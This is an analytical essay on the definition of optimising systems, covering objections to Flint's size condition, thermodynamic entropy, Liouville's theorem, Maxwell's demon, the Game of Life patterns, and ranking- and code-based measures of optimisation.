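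*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises a different objection to the size condition. In an infinite configuration space, a square-root algorithm may converge to a neighbourhood of the root that is the same size as its basin, the positive numbers, although the algorithm has intuitively done optimisation work. The two sets are the same size if size means how many numbers a set contains, since even a short interval contains as many as the whole positive line. If size means length, the neighbourhood is smaller than the basin, so the objection no longer applies. Using length doesn't resolve the chess-set keeper example, because its target set and basin are the same set and so have the same size under any measure.

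Dropping the size condition would readmit the bottle cap and the rock on the beach. Flint has a better reply, which is to consider the whole room. Suppose the pieces are in position and a cat is in the room. Wherever the cat starts, the AI removes it before it reaches the board. The basin now includes states with the cat on the windowsill or under the table, while the target set contains only states with the cat outside and the pieces untouched. If someone lets the cat back in, the AI removes it again. The AI therefore optimises the room, even though it never has to restore the board.

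The same treatment doesn't help the bottle cap, because a water molecule that bounces off the cap keeps moving and will hit it again, so the water doesn't settle into a smaller set of states. It does help a glass case over the chess set. A cat that leaps at the case slides off and lands on the floor, so the room goes from a wide range of states to a narrower one with the pieces still in position. To rank the AI above the case, Flint would have to point out that the AI can also deal with a burglar who has a key. That would again grade systems by the kinds of disturbance they survive, as with the ball and the robot.

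### A goal of ever greater speed

Ngo raised the opposite problem, a goal that no state satisfies. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their present speed, so no set of states can serve as the target. Flint agreed that a target set can't represent a goal with no end point. Flint's essay had already included such a case, a person trying to make money with no upper limit on their bank balance. Flint had called this interesting and taken a high balance as the target.

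A threshold of that kind is a poor substitute. Suppose a car on an endless road gains 2 metres a second every second, and its speed has no upper limit. If the target is any speed above 100 metres a second, the car reaches it from rest in 50 seconds. If something slows the car by 30 metres a second on the way, it reaches the target 15 seconds later. This looks like an optimising system, except that the target is hardly small relative to the basin, since it contains every possible speed above 100 metres a second. The number 100 is also arbitrary, since the driver keeps accelerating after passing it.

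The car does not return to its old course either. It stays 30 metres a second slower than an undisturbed car forever, just as a satellite keeps the effect of a push. The driver's tendency to accelerate is what survives the disturbance. Ngo took cases like this as a reason to replace the target set with a ranking of states, but Flint worried that some ranking would fit any system.

In practice every vehicle has a limit. If air resistance limits the car to 60 metres a second, the car returns to that speed after anything slows it down, so 60 can serve as a target. A car with a brick on its accelerator does the same, so the two behave alike until the first car's driver stops, takes the engine apart and finds a way to reach 70.

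## 2020 to 2025: thermal equilibrium and heat death

Most things drift towards thermal equilibrium, where every part is at the same temperature. Readers of *The ground of optimization* raised several examples of this, and Flint answered them with the size condition. That condition excludes a cooling rock only if we count states in a way that also excludes the house-builders.

### Hot rocks and rotting leaves

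One example was a metal bar whose temperature evens out, and does so again after someone briefly holds a lighter to one end. In a ten-centimetre copper bar that loses no heat to its surroundings, about 96 per cent of a temperature difference between the ends disappears in half a minute. The basin is broad, the target seems narrow and the bar recovers from disturbances, so it appears to meet the definition.

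Another commenter asked about a hot rock, which cools to the temperature of the air, and a leaf, which rots into soil from almost any starting condition. People get wrinkled as they age, and an unsharpened knife gets blunt. The commenter worried that anything that looks different when old would count as optimising for looking old.

Flint's essay had already dealt with the largest example, the universe approaching heat death. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system tends to increase until it can increase no further. The most disordered arrangements would be the target, but Flint observes that nearly all arrangements are very disordered. One picked at random would almost certainly be a nearly uniform gas with no stars. The target is therefore almost the whole basin, so the universe fails the size condition.

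Flint gave the same answer about the leaf and the ageing body. For the rock, Flint said we have to consider the rock and the air together, because most ways of sharing the energy between them leave both at about the same temperature.

To check this, we need a more exact idea of entropy. A microstate is a full specification of every particle, while a macrostate is a coarse description, such as a temperature, that many microstates share. *Generalized Stat Mech*, an introduction to the subject on LessWrong, defines the entropy of a macrostate as the logarithm of the number of microstates consistent with it. Bağcı and Norton, in *On Norton’s No-Go Result*, discuss a formula of Einstein's that turns a difference in entropy back into a ratio of numbers:

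microstates away from equilibrium / microstates at equilibrium = exp(−ΔS/k).

Here ΔS is the entropy the system would gain by going to equilibrium, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Suppose a one-kilogram rock at 60 °C lies in a large room at 20 °C, and the rock gives up 800 joules for each degree it cools. By the time it reaches 20 °C, its entropy has fallen by about 102 joules per kelvin and the room's has risen by about 109, so the total has risen by about 7. According to the formula, for every microstate with the rock still hot there are about 10 to the power of 2 × 10²³ with the rock at room temperature. Flint is therefore right if we count microstates.

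### Ten thousand molecules in a box

The verdict changes if we count something else. Suppose a box holds 10,000 gas molecules, all in the left half at first. For simplicity, a microstate records only which half each molecule is in, and the macrostate is the number of molecules on the left. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ microstates but only 10,001 macrostates, from 0 to 10,000.

The gas spreads out, and soon each half holds about 5,000 molecules. Let the target be every arrangement with between 49 and 51 per cent of them on the left. This target contains just over 95 per cent of the microstates but only about 2 per cent of the macrostates (the 201 out of 10,001 with 4,900 to 5,100 molecules on the left).

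In the exchange with Ngo, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target relative to the basin. On Yudkowsky's scale of bits, with all arrangements as the basin, the gas scores less than 0.1 bits if we count microstates and about 5.6 bits if we count macrostates. The difference grows with more gas. In a litre of air, which has more than 10²² molecules, a negligible share of the microstates have an imbalance of over 1 per cent, so the target contains practically all the microstates but still only about 2 per cent of the macrostates.

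The commenter who gave the metal bar example noted that the result depends on whether states are counted as macrostates or microstates. Counted in macrostates, heat death is a tiny target, perhaps a single state, and the universe is an extremely powerful optimiser that takes almost forever to finish. Counted in microstates, the commenter argued, the target should be the same as the basin, because an individual low-entropy microstate is no less likely than any other. A gas soon leaves the microstate with every molecule on the left, but it leaves any particular spread-out microstate just as soon. The commenter preferred macrostates because people care about them and naturally divide up the world that way.

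That is a good reason for describing a gas by macrostates, but a weaker one for giving each macrostate equal weight. If someone records only whether the gas is mostly on the left, mostly on the right or evenly spread, there are three macrostates, and the target is a third of them instead of a fiftieth. Counting microstates at least doesn't depend on how finely someone labels the gas.

The reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected to the size condition. This reader considered a system a strong optimiser if it gets nearly everything in its basin into the target, and so considered heat death a strong case. The reader would call the universe an optimising system because it tends towards a smaller set of states, even if only slightly smaller.

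But a target that covers most of the possibilities is easy to hit, and Flint's condition reflects this. An archer who lands every arrow in a bullseye covering 95 per cent of a wall hasn't shown much skill.

### Why a closed system has no attractors

Counting microstates is also a problem for Flint's definition because of Liouville's theorem in mechanics, which applies to isolated systems described by the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle.

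*Introduction to Liouville's Theorem*, lecture notes from the University of Virginia, explains the theorem with many falling bodies. Each body is a point on a plane of position and momentum, and at first the points fill a small square. The bodies falling faster get ahead of the others, so the square leans over into a parallelogram, but its area stays the same. No point can cross the edge, because two trajectories never meet. In a Stanford chapter, *Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities*, the bodies are weights on springs, and the patch of points rotates, returning to its starting place after one full oscillation.

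For a single particle, the proof takes two lines. If x is its position, p its momentum and m its mass, then

x changes at the rate p/m, and p changes at the rate F(x),

where F is the force. A patch can widen in the x direction only if the rate of change of x depends on x, and it can widen in the p direction only if the rate of change of p depends on p. Neither does, so the patch shears but keeps its area. Drag adds −cp/m to the second rate, which does depend on p, and the area then shrinks at the rate c/m, as it does for the ball in the valley.

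Drag, however, is only the combined effect of many molecules. As the ball slows down, it gives energy to the molecules of the air and the bowl. If we include those molecules in the state, the drag term disappears, the forces depend only on where everything is, and the total volume of possible states stays the same. The ball's share of that volume shrinks because the molecules' share grows.

A closed system of this kind can't have an attractor smaller than its basin. If every state in a region ends up in a target set by a certain time, the states reached at that time fill the same volume as the region and all lie inside the target. The target must therefore be at least as large as the region.

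The spreading gas is consistent with this, although it starts in one corner of its state space and appears to fill the rest. The region of starting states stretches into ever finer threads that wind through the whole space, but its total volume stays the same. It seems to have spread everywhere only to someone who can't see the threads. The gas also doesn't stay spread out for ever, because a system confined to a bounded region of state space almost always returns close to where it started eventually. With ten molecules, all of them will be on the left in about one in a thousand observations, but with 10,000 molecules this will happen in about one in 10³⁰¹⁰.

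Dovetail mentions a similar difficulty in *Defining optimization*. In an ergodic system, whose trajectories eventually wander all over the state space, optimisation is in some sense impossible. The laws of physics often produce such systems, yet we regularly see what looks like optimisation, so Dovetail suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

None of this physics was new in 2020. Yudkowsky's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, written twelve years earlier, presents the conservation of volume in state space as the physical law underlying the second law. It matters for Flint's definition because the opening summary of Flint's essay requires a closed system, and the section on gradient descent insists on describing a computer by the physical configuration of its atoms. Under both requirements, no system moves from a larger set of states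 into a smaller one.

Flint could reply that a configuration includes the positions of atoms but not their speeds. The volume of positions alone can shrink, as when water vapour condenses in an insulated flask and the molecules crowd into droplets while the heat this releases speeds them up. But without the speeds, the state no longer determines what happens next, and the condensing vapour would count as an optimising system. Flint may not have minded, having told one commenter that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in a central spot would qualify.

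### A mushroom and a building crew

Some readers noticed that other things besides the rock raise entropy. One imagined a sealed container of soil, air and fungal spores. The reader argued that if a growing tree is an optimising system, a growing mushroom should be one too. But the atoms in the container have far more possible arrangements once the mushroom has grown than they did when the soil's nutrients were intact.

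The extra microstates come mostly from the heat and gas that the fungus gives off as it feeds. Burning one gram of sugar at room temperature raises total entropy by about 54 joules per kelvin. By Einstein's formula, this increase multiplies the number of available microstates by a number with more than 10²⁴ digits. Although a mushroom looks more orderly than soil, its shape makes hardly any difference to a number of that size.

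The same is true of Flint's building crew in their sealed chamber. Suppose the house has 10,000 bricks, each of which could have ended up in any of a million places. Putting them all in the right places lowers their entropy by about 200,000 bits, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per kelvin. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which raises the entropy of the surrounding air by about a third of a joule per kelvin every second. In one second, a resting builder therefore produces more than 10¹⁷ times as much entropy as all the bricks lose.

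The same is true of the ball in the valley. The one-kilogram ball that starts 10 centimetres from the bottom has only a twentieth of a joule to lose, but that energy can be arranged in so many more ways as heat that the ball is at the bottom in nearly all the microstates with the same total energy. Another commenter made this point about the ball and the billiard table, where the energy can make a ball roll in only a few ways but can make the molecules vibrate in vastly more. The collapsing planets and the black hole that Flint accepted would fail in the same way if we counted the heat and radiation they produce.

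Flint used different standards for the rock and the house. Flint counted the microstates of the rock and air together, but for the house counted arrangements of building materials and ignored the heat. If we apply the first standard to both, they both fail the size condition. If we instead describe the rock by the feature that interests us, as Flint did with the house, it moves from a wide range of temperatures to a narrow one and meets the condition.

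In a discussion of evaporating water, a commenter similarly noted that people and robots heat their surroundings whenever they do mechanical work, so a definition that excludes everything that tends to increase entropy would exclude them too. A definition could still exclude systems whose only tendency is to increase entropy, but we would then have to say what other tendency a builder has. The obvious answer is a tendency to produce houses, but this describes the outcome by its macrostate, and the bar tends to produce even temperatures in the same sense.

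### An external power source and a time limit

The section on entropy in Flint's essay deals with a different problem. If someone sealed up the builders for long enough, their power would run out, the house would crumble and the chamber would end up full of gas. Flint admits that in this sense there are no optimising systems, but doesn't find this very serious, since engineers say that a thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature without adding that both will eventually fall apart. Flint still offers two possible repairs. We could assume that each system has an outside power source, or require it to tend towards its target only up to some time T.

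The power source makes the examples more realistic. Flint's tree stands in a sealed region, where it would soon run out of light, while a real tree takes in sunlight and gives off heat. Tooby (2023), an evolutionary psychologist, notes that organisms are open systems in this sense, so entropy can fall locally while it rises overall. Once energy can cross the boundary, Liouville's theorem no longer applies to the tree's region alone, and the states inside it can converge.

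A power source isn't enough on its own, because the tree would overheat if sunlight entered its region and no heat escaped. A commenter therefore revised the repair to require both a source of low-entropy energy and somewhere to get rid of entropy. In this version, a system that reduces its own possibilities by some number of bits must get rid of at least that many bits of entropy.

The rock in the cool room can already release entropy into the air. It doesn't need a power source, but the repaired definition doesn't exclude systems that leave an available one unused. Allowing systems to release entropy therefore makes the definition include the rock again as well as the tree.

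We could go further and require the system to *use* low-entropy energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the physics of systems that take in energy, explains how such energy differs from heat. Surroundings at a fixed temperature can supply only heat, which is already degraded, whereas a driving force can do mechanical or chemical work. The post's examples of driven systems include a regularly shaken Petri dish and a puddle of primordial soup occasionally struck by lightning.

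This requirement excludes the cooling rock. It also excludes the ball in the valley, which Flint wanted to count as an optimiser, though few others would object to leaving it out. But it still allows the room described in the discussion of Nagel, which has a constant electric heater and no thermostat. That room uses high-grade energy all the time and returns to 20 °C after someone opens a window, yet it regulates nothing. A metal bar with a heater at one end likewise settles into a steady temperature gradient and returns to it if someone warms the middle. Any system that meets the requirement is being driven by something, but so are many systems that don't seem to optimise.

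The time limit is simpler but solves fewer of the problems. It lets building a house count as optimisation, since we can stop watching before the house crumbles, and it fits Dovetail's idea that optimisation is temporary. It also excludes heat death, which won't arrive before any T that an engineer would choose. But it doesn't exclude the copper bar or the rock. The bar's temperature evens out in under a minute and the rock cools within hours, while a house takes months to build, so any limit long enough for the house is also long enough for them.

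A time limit also doesn't avoid the constraint of Liouville's theorem, because a set of states keeps the same phase-space volume at every moment. If every state in the basin has reached the target by the deadline, the target is at least as large as the basin. Of the two repairs, only opening the boundary allows states to converge at the finest level of description.

### Three ways to pay for a loss of entropy

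*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a December 2025 post by Daniel C, gives a fuller account of how this can happen. It begins with much the same picture as Flint's, in which scattered building materials end up as one particular house. Daniel C treats this as a fall in entropy, because the materials could have been in many places at the start and can be in only a few at the end. The whole world can't behave like this, since the laws of physics are reversible and two different microstates never turn into the same one. Optimisation can therefore happen only in a subsystem, and total entropy must not fall.

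Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it optimises, and the rest of the environment, and describes three ways the agent can offset the subsystem's loss of entropy.

The first is to release waste heat into the environment, as the builders do.

The second is to move the entropy into the agent's own memory. Daniel C's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that works a small door between the two halves of a box of gas. It opens the door only for molecules coming from the left, until all of them are on the right. Each molecule may have started on the right or come through the door, and the gas no longer shows which. Because the laws of physics are reversible, that information must survive somewhere, so the demon's memory has to record it. For our 10,000 molecules, the record usually takes about 10,000 bits.

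The third way uses knowledge that the agent already has. Suppose a molecule is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the demon's memory correctly records which. The molecule and the memory together have two possible states, because the memory always matches the molecule. The demon moves the molecule to the right if the memory contains "left", and otherwise leaves it alone. There are still two possible joint states, because the memory may contain either word. But the molecule is now certainly on the right, so its own entropy has fallen by one bit without a rise anywhere else. The demon can do this only once, because its memory is no longer correlated with the molecule's position.

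The second and third ways can't go on indefinitely, because any real memory fills up and any stock of knowledge runs out. The demon has to release at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit to empty its memory at room temperature. An agent that works for long enough therefore has to use the first way.

Daniel C's measure of entropy also bears on the dispute about what to count. It groups microstates into macrostates but takes account of how large each macrostate is, by averaging

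log₂(size of macrostate / probability of macrostate).

Suppose the number of molecules on the left is equally likely to start at any value from 0 to 10,000. If we ignore the sizes of the macrostates, the entropy falls from about 13.3 bits to about 7.7 as the gas evens out, which looks like optimisation. If we include the sizes, the entropy rises from about 7,200 bits to 10,000. So we can describe the gas by macrostates, as the metal-bar commenter wanted, without concluding that a sealed box of gas is optimising.

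This measure still depends on the probabilities that somebody assigns. Daniel C finds that unsatisfactory, since the demon's ability to sort molecules depends on how much free memory it has, whatever an onlooker believes. The post therefore turns to the algorithmic thermodynamics of Aram Ebtekar, with whom Daniel C has been working. In the simplest case, the algorithmic entropy of a state is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. If the 10,000 molecules alternated between left and right down a numbered list, a very short program could describe them, and the demon could store its record in a few dozen bits. A typical random list can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself. The length depends on which computer runs the program, though Daniel C cites an argument that the difference is small for realistic computers.

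Algorithmic entropy would make the amount of optimisation more objective, as Flint wanted. Someone must still choose how to divide the microstates into macrostates, though the theory requires that the chance of moving to each macrostate depend only on the present one. Someone must also choose which part of the world to treat as the subsystem, and the theory doesn't determine that choice.

### The cooling rock as a subsystem

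Suppose we pick the hot rock as the subsystem. Its entropy falls by 102 joules per kelvin, or about 10²⁵ bits, while the air's entropy rises by 109 joules per kelvin. Waste heat offsets the rock's entropy loss, just as it does in the builders' case. The rock therefore optimises if the only requirement is that a subsystem lose entropy while the total does not fall, and it loses far more entropy than the bricks do.

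Daniel C's scheme includes an agent, which the rock example lacks. But the post explains how an agent can meet the physical requirements of optimisation without saying what makes something an agent, so we can't use it to exclude the rock unless we already know that nothing in the room is an agent. An account of those requirements doesn't need to define agents, but the omission leaves unsolved Flint's original problem of recognising optimisation without first dividing the world into an agent and everything else.

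The rock is also a reason to doubt that a fall in entropy is the right test. If the rock starts at 0 °C, its entropy rises by about 56 joules per kelvin as it warms to 20 °C. The test would therefore count it as optimising only when it starts hot, even though it reaches the same temperature in the same room by the same process either way. The test also gives the wrong answer for someone boiling a kettle, who is clearly trying to get the water to a particular temperature and raises its entropy by doing so. Considering only the uncertainty about the water's temperature would fix this, since that uncertainty falls, but the same test would count the rock as optimising whether it starts hot or cold.

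Perhaps the subsystem's final state is what matters, and a definition could require the target to be away from equilibrium. The rock, the bar and the rotten leaf all end up in or near equilibrium with their surroundings, while a refrigerator keeps food colder than the kitchen and a living tree holds off decay. Tooby quotes the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who thought organisms were so puzzling because they avoid "the rapid decay into the inert state".

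A candle flame would meet that requirement. It stays far hotter than the room while the wax lasts and recovers its shape after a light puff of air. Tooby considers the appeal to open systems true but far from complete, because the order that distinguishes organisms is highly functional, and a flow of energy alone doesn't explain that.

The requirement would also exclude people whose goal is equilibrium. A painter who stirs two colours together wants them evenly mixed. A cook who stands a pan of hot soup in cold water wants the soup to cool, and puts the pan back if someone takes it out.

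## 2020 to 2024: targets chosen to fit, and attempts to restrict the description

Whether a cooling rock meets the size condition depends on whether we count microstates or macrostates, which is a choice about how to describe the rock. Flint's definition also requires someone to choose a configuration space and a target set. Several readers of *The ground of optimization* worried that an observer could make almost anything count as optimisation by choosing these to fit.

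### Yellow leaves and blunt knives

Chantiel, the commenter who had asked about hot rocks and rotting leaves, thought Flint's answer about entropy didn't cover every case. A leaf drying in the sun turns from green to yellow, whatever shade of green it starts with. A knife that nobody sharpens gets blunter. A spaceship leaving the Earth gets further away. Chantiel asked whether these were optimising for yellowness, bluntness and distance.

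Flint can't exclude the leaf and the knife for raising total entropy without also losing the builders.

The knife meets the definition rather well if we treat it and the cook who uses it as one system. The basin is every edge from razor-sharp to blunt, and the target is every edge too blunt to slice a tomato. If someone sharpens the knife, the cook's chopping blunts it again, even though the cook would much prefer a sharp knife.

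The spaceship is a weaker example. If someone reverses its velocity while it is coasting, it falls back towards the Earth and doesn't turn round again. It also has no final distance to settle at, and the goal of ever greater speed has the same problem.

Chantiel's general objection was that if something tends to look different when old, we can say it optimises for the traits that go with being old. This is right about traits that level off, such as colour and bluntness, because things that start out different end up similar. It is less convincing for traits that only accumulate. A tree adds a ring every year, so one that starts ten rings ahead of another stays ten ahead.

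The commenter who raised the metal bar also gave a neater example, the bottle cap. Flint had excluded the cap as an optimiser by considering where the water goes. But the plastic springs back when squeezed, so the cap "optimises" for its own shape. The basin of attraction is the set of mildly squashed shapes, and the target is the cap's usual shape.

A general way to find such targets is to pick any set of starting states, let the system run for an hour, and make the target all the states it could then be in. The system is bound to reach this target from every starting state, so only the size condition can exclude it. The method therefore works whenever different starting states end up alike, which is roughly what Ashby said about everything that runs to an equilibrium.

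### Extra bits and a wider basin

Another commenter showed how to raise a system's score without changing anything of interest. Suppose that the basin contains B states and the target T, so that the system scores log₂(B/T) bits. Now add k extra bits to the description, and suppose that the dynamics set them all to zero at every step. Each state in the basin now comes in 2ᵏ versions, but the system always ends up with the extra bits at zero, so the target still has T states. The score becomes

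log₂(2ᵏB/T) = log₂(B/T) + k.

If we record a marble's position as one of 1,000 places and it always ends up in the same one, it scores about 10 bits. Adding 90 bits to the description raises the score to about 100. A rock that stays on a beach scores zero, because B and T are equal, but the same addition raises its score to 90 bits.

Forbidding invented bits would not exclude the commenter's other example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. A 64-bit variable gives 64 bits and a million-bit variable gives a million, and these bits are real. Setting the larger variable to zero seems no harder, so the commenter suggested considering how many other optimising systems would have the same target.

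The extra bits raise the score only if the target requires them to be zero. If the target ignores them, it also contains 2ᵏ versions of each of its original states, so the ratio doesn't change. Much of the problem with the configuration space therefore comes from the choice of target.

The reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found a case where the choice of basin changes the verdict. A bottle of water stands in a sealed room, and its cap lets water molecules in but never out. If the basin contains only arrangements with all the water in the bottle, it is the same as the target, and the system isn't optimising. If the basin contains arrangements with water anywhere in the room, the system is optimising, because stray molecules bounce around until they hit the cap and go in. The score rises from zero to an enormous number of bits, yet the bottle and its cap behave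 exactly as before. (A real cap of this kind would need a power source, since otherwise it would be a Maxwell's demon that never paid for its work.)

The freedom to choose a basin is fairly easy to remove. In dynamical systems theory, the basin is the set of all states that lead to the attractor, so nobody can choose a smaller one. By that rule the one-way cap counts as optimising and an ordinary cap doesn't, because an ordinary cap never brings in water from the room. The reader similarly suggested always describing a system with a basin larger than its target, and then checking whether it behaves as the definition requires.

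The same reader's treatment of the billiard table is more doubtful. Without friction and with perfectly bouncy balls, each ball would eventually fall into a pocket, so the reader made "all balls in pockets" the target and counted friction as a perturbation. On this view, the table is an optimising system even if friction always stops some balls before they reach a pocket, because Flint's wordings only require a system to tend towards its target. But if a force that never stops can count as a perturbation, so can the upward push of a shelf on a book, and the book would then count as tending towards the centre of the Earth.

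### Simple targets and natural ones

The commenter who proposed the extra bits also suggested fixing the problem by using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space. This excludes bits added for no reason, because they lengthen the description without helping to predict anything else. It doesn't exclude the million-bit variable, which is really there and takes only a few words to describe.

The commenter noted that observers might also disagree about what is simple. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is the basis of algorithmic entropy and has the same problem, because it depends on the programming language. But for any two languages, the lengths can differ by no more than a fixed amount. The commenter hoped for a similar limit on how much observers could disagree about the amount of optimisation, but thought it might be impossible.

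We could also require the target to be simple. That would exclude a list of a million unrelated arrangements of billiard balls, but not "yellow", "blunt" or "all the balls at rest", which are about as simple as targets get. "A house that matches this blueprint" takes much longer to specify, so a length limit strict enough to exclude the knife going blunt would also exclude the builders.

Others have appealed to what people find natural or interesting. In Shah's account of agents, building a chair counts as a task, but putting the air molecules into any of a particular list of configurations doesn't. One commenter thought that in practice we mostly rely on this kind of judgement, and say that a system optimises when its end states seem to us to form a natural class. What seems natural depends on what we have seen before. People who live among houses find "house" an obvious category, and they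 build more houses, which makes the category more obvious to their children.

That seems a fair description of how people judge these cases. But as a condition in the definition, it would make optimisation depend on the observer's upbringing, whereas Flint wanted optimisation to be a fact about the system. It would also still include the knife, because "blunt" is as useful a category to cooks as "house" is to builders.

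### A world with known rules

Conway's Game of Life provides a cleaner test, because everyone agrees on its configuration space. It is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, used this world to define some of Flint's terms precisely.

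They represent the thing under study as a finite pattern of live cells and its surroundings as another pattern, called a context. Placing the first pattern in a context, with a one-cell margin around it, gives a starting board. A target is any set of boards. The pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the game reaches the target from the starting board for each context. The basin is the largest such set of contexts, so nobody can shrink it the way they could with the one-way cap.

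Disturbances come from inside the game. Disturbing a pattern after 100 steps means including something in the context that will hit it then. This fits Kosoy's argument that a perturbation just gives the system another starting state. In the discussion below the post, Krakovna and Kumar accepted that this approach probably can't represent some perturbations from outside the game. For example, some boards have no possible predecessor, so only someone outside the game can produce them.

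They matched four of Flint's examples with patterns in Life.

| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | What it does | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a square of four live cells | Stays as it is | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider, five cells that travel diagonally | Doesn't return to its old path after a collision | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys certain oncoming gliders and is left alone on the board | Yes |
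| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would go looking for other patterns to destroy | Yes |

The verdict on the block is open to question because, as a commenter pointed out, a block recovers from the deletion of any one cell. The empty corner has exactly three live neighbours, so it comes alive again at the next step. The whole block and the four versions missing one cell all lead to the whole block, so the basin has five states and the target has one. The reply was that a block doesn't survive new live cells next to it, so most random disturbances that touch it would probably destroy it.

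Most patterns in Life are fragile, and an eater survives only gliders that arrive along the right path. In 2021 nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell. Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many self-maintaining patterns in various ways in *Resilient Life* and found that resilience was rare. The eater and the block therefore differ mainly in which disturbances they survive, and treating gliders as more important than missing cells is a choice.

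The post originally counted death, in the form of an empty board, as an optimising system too. A commenter objected that there are too many ways of being dead, or of having high entropy, for either to be a small target, which was much the same as Flint's reason for excluding heat death. Krakovna and Kumar replied that they meant a single board with no live cells, which a great many boards lead to. They agreed that death or high entropy in the usual sense might be too large a target. The two sides were talking about different sets, since a typical disordered board in Life is full of debris rather than empty.

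Krakovna and Kumar then dropped the example for a different reason. If the empty board counts as an optimising system because stray cells on it die out, then so does every finite pattern, since stray cells around it die out too.

This effect can be large. Suppose a block sits in the middle of a region 1,000 cells square, and every fourth cell in every fourth row is marked, apart from a few near the block. Each of the roughly 62,500 marked cells can start alive or dead, which gives about 2⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible boards. A lone live cell dies in one step without producing others, so all these boards turn into the same board, with just the block on it. The block therefore scores about 62,500 bits, although it does nothing. These are like the commenter's extra bits, except that they come from the rules of the game.

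A commenter on the post suggested dividing the world into parts that don't affect one another. Suppose two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide. The universe as a whole is an optimising system whose target is the collision, but it would be odd to credit people on Earth with it. If we divide the Life board in the same way, the stray cells become 62,500 separate systems worth one bit each, and their bits no longer count towards the block. This is the best answer to the problem of the extra bits, but it doesn't affect the leaf or knife examples, where the change happens in the object itself.

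Even in this simple world, Krakovna and Kumar didn't settle on a way to measure the size of a target. They considered counting boards, counting live cells and using Kolmogorov complexity, but none seemed clearly right.

Life also differs from physics in that many boards can lead to the same next board, whereas two physical microstates never merge. This merging makes targets easy to find. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Alex Altair, a researcher who works on formal definitions of optimisation, recommended studying worlds without it. Altair noted that long-term optimisation is impossible in a reversible world with finitely many states, because the system visits every state it can reach equally often.

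### A ranking in place of a target

Ngo wanted to drop the target set. Flint's essay doesn't define what it means to evolve towards a target. If the system has to reach the target, the definition should require that. If it only has to get closer, we need to rank all the states by how close they are, and then there is little point in also separating the target from the rest. An optimising system would then be one that tends to move up a ranking despite perturbations. Kosoy also thought that, for agents, degrees of success were more natural than a division into good and bad states.

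Flint objected that every system would then qualify, since we can always invent a ranking that explains what it does. We could require the ranking to be compact, or more compact than rival explanations, but Flint found this "quite dicey".

Ngo answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens, even after someone moves the rock out of the box. He asked what ranking this system is moving up. Ranking all states equally doesn't help, because that is like choosing a target set that contains everything. Flint agreed that such a system should score zero, and became more hopeful about rankings.

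Flint's claim about every system was too strong. An ideal satellite returns to exactly the same state after each orbit, so a ranking that rose all the way round would have to place that state above itself. But the claim is right about any deterministic system that keeps changing and never repeats a state. We can rank every state below the states that follow it and fill in the rest as we like. If someone pushes the system into another state, it climbs the ranking from there. The yellowing leaf and the spaceship both pass this test, although the spaceship had no suitable target set. An unrestricted ranking therefore lets in more cases than a target set does.

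Flint also worried about ranking states by entropy, because most physical systems would move up that ranking. The ranking would be almost flat, with nearly all states close to the top, and Flint asked whether anyone knew a measure that would give such a ranking a low score.

Altair offered one in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). We start with a ranking and a probability for each state. A state then scores

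log₂(1 / probability of a state ranked at least as high).

This is Yudkowsky's formula with probabilities in place of counting. If we toss three coins and rank the results by the number of heads, three heads scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because half of the eight possible results have at least two heads. The amount of optimisation between two moments is the difference between their scores. Suppose we rank the microstates of a gas by entropy and all microstates are equally probable. As the gas spreads through a box, it typically gains about one bit, which is no more than a microstate picked at random would score.

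That answers Flint's question, but someone now has to choose the probabilities as well as the ranking. Altair imagines dropping probes on a cloudy planet, where they roll to the bottoms of craters that nobody can see. If a crater is 10 kilometres across and a probe ends up within 50 metres of the centre, it scores about 13 bits if we thought it was equally likely to end up anywhere in the crater, but less than 0.1 bits if we knew about the slope and were 95 per cent sure that it would roll there. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimisation and that balls in basins optimise, and told a reader that solar flares probably do too.

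In *Order-theoretic optimization*, Dovetail defends rankings by arguing that a theorem that assumes less about a system applies to more systems. Dovetail also concedes that a ranking alone isn't enough to determine which of two systems optimises more strongly.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes this point about uncertain outcomes. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. One robot brings about the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise. Another brings about the second best nine times out of ten and the worst otherwise. We can't determine from the ranking alone which robot does better.

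We can use Altair's bits to decide between the robots, but the result depends on the initial probabilities of the outcomes. If the four outcomes are equally probable, the first robot averages about 1.2 bits and the second 0.9. If the probabilities from best to worst are 40, 10, 40 and 10 per cent, the first averages only 0.7 and the second still averages 0.9. The 2024 post concludes that once we add such numbers we are maximising a value function, which casts doubt on whether it is useful to start from a ranking.

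### Codes and the last state

Wentworth had already connected optimisation with value functions in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code uses fewer bits for states that are more probable under the model it is based on, so a state with probability p gets about log₂(1/p) bits. In Wentworth's account, optimising the world means reducing the average number of bits needed to describe it in some fixed code.

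Suppose some bricks have 1,024 possible arrangements, one of which is a house. A code that gives the house a probability of one half uses 1 bit for it and about 11 bits for any other arrangement. When builders turn a heap of bricks into the house, they shorten the description by about 10 bits.

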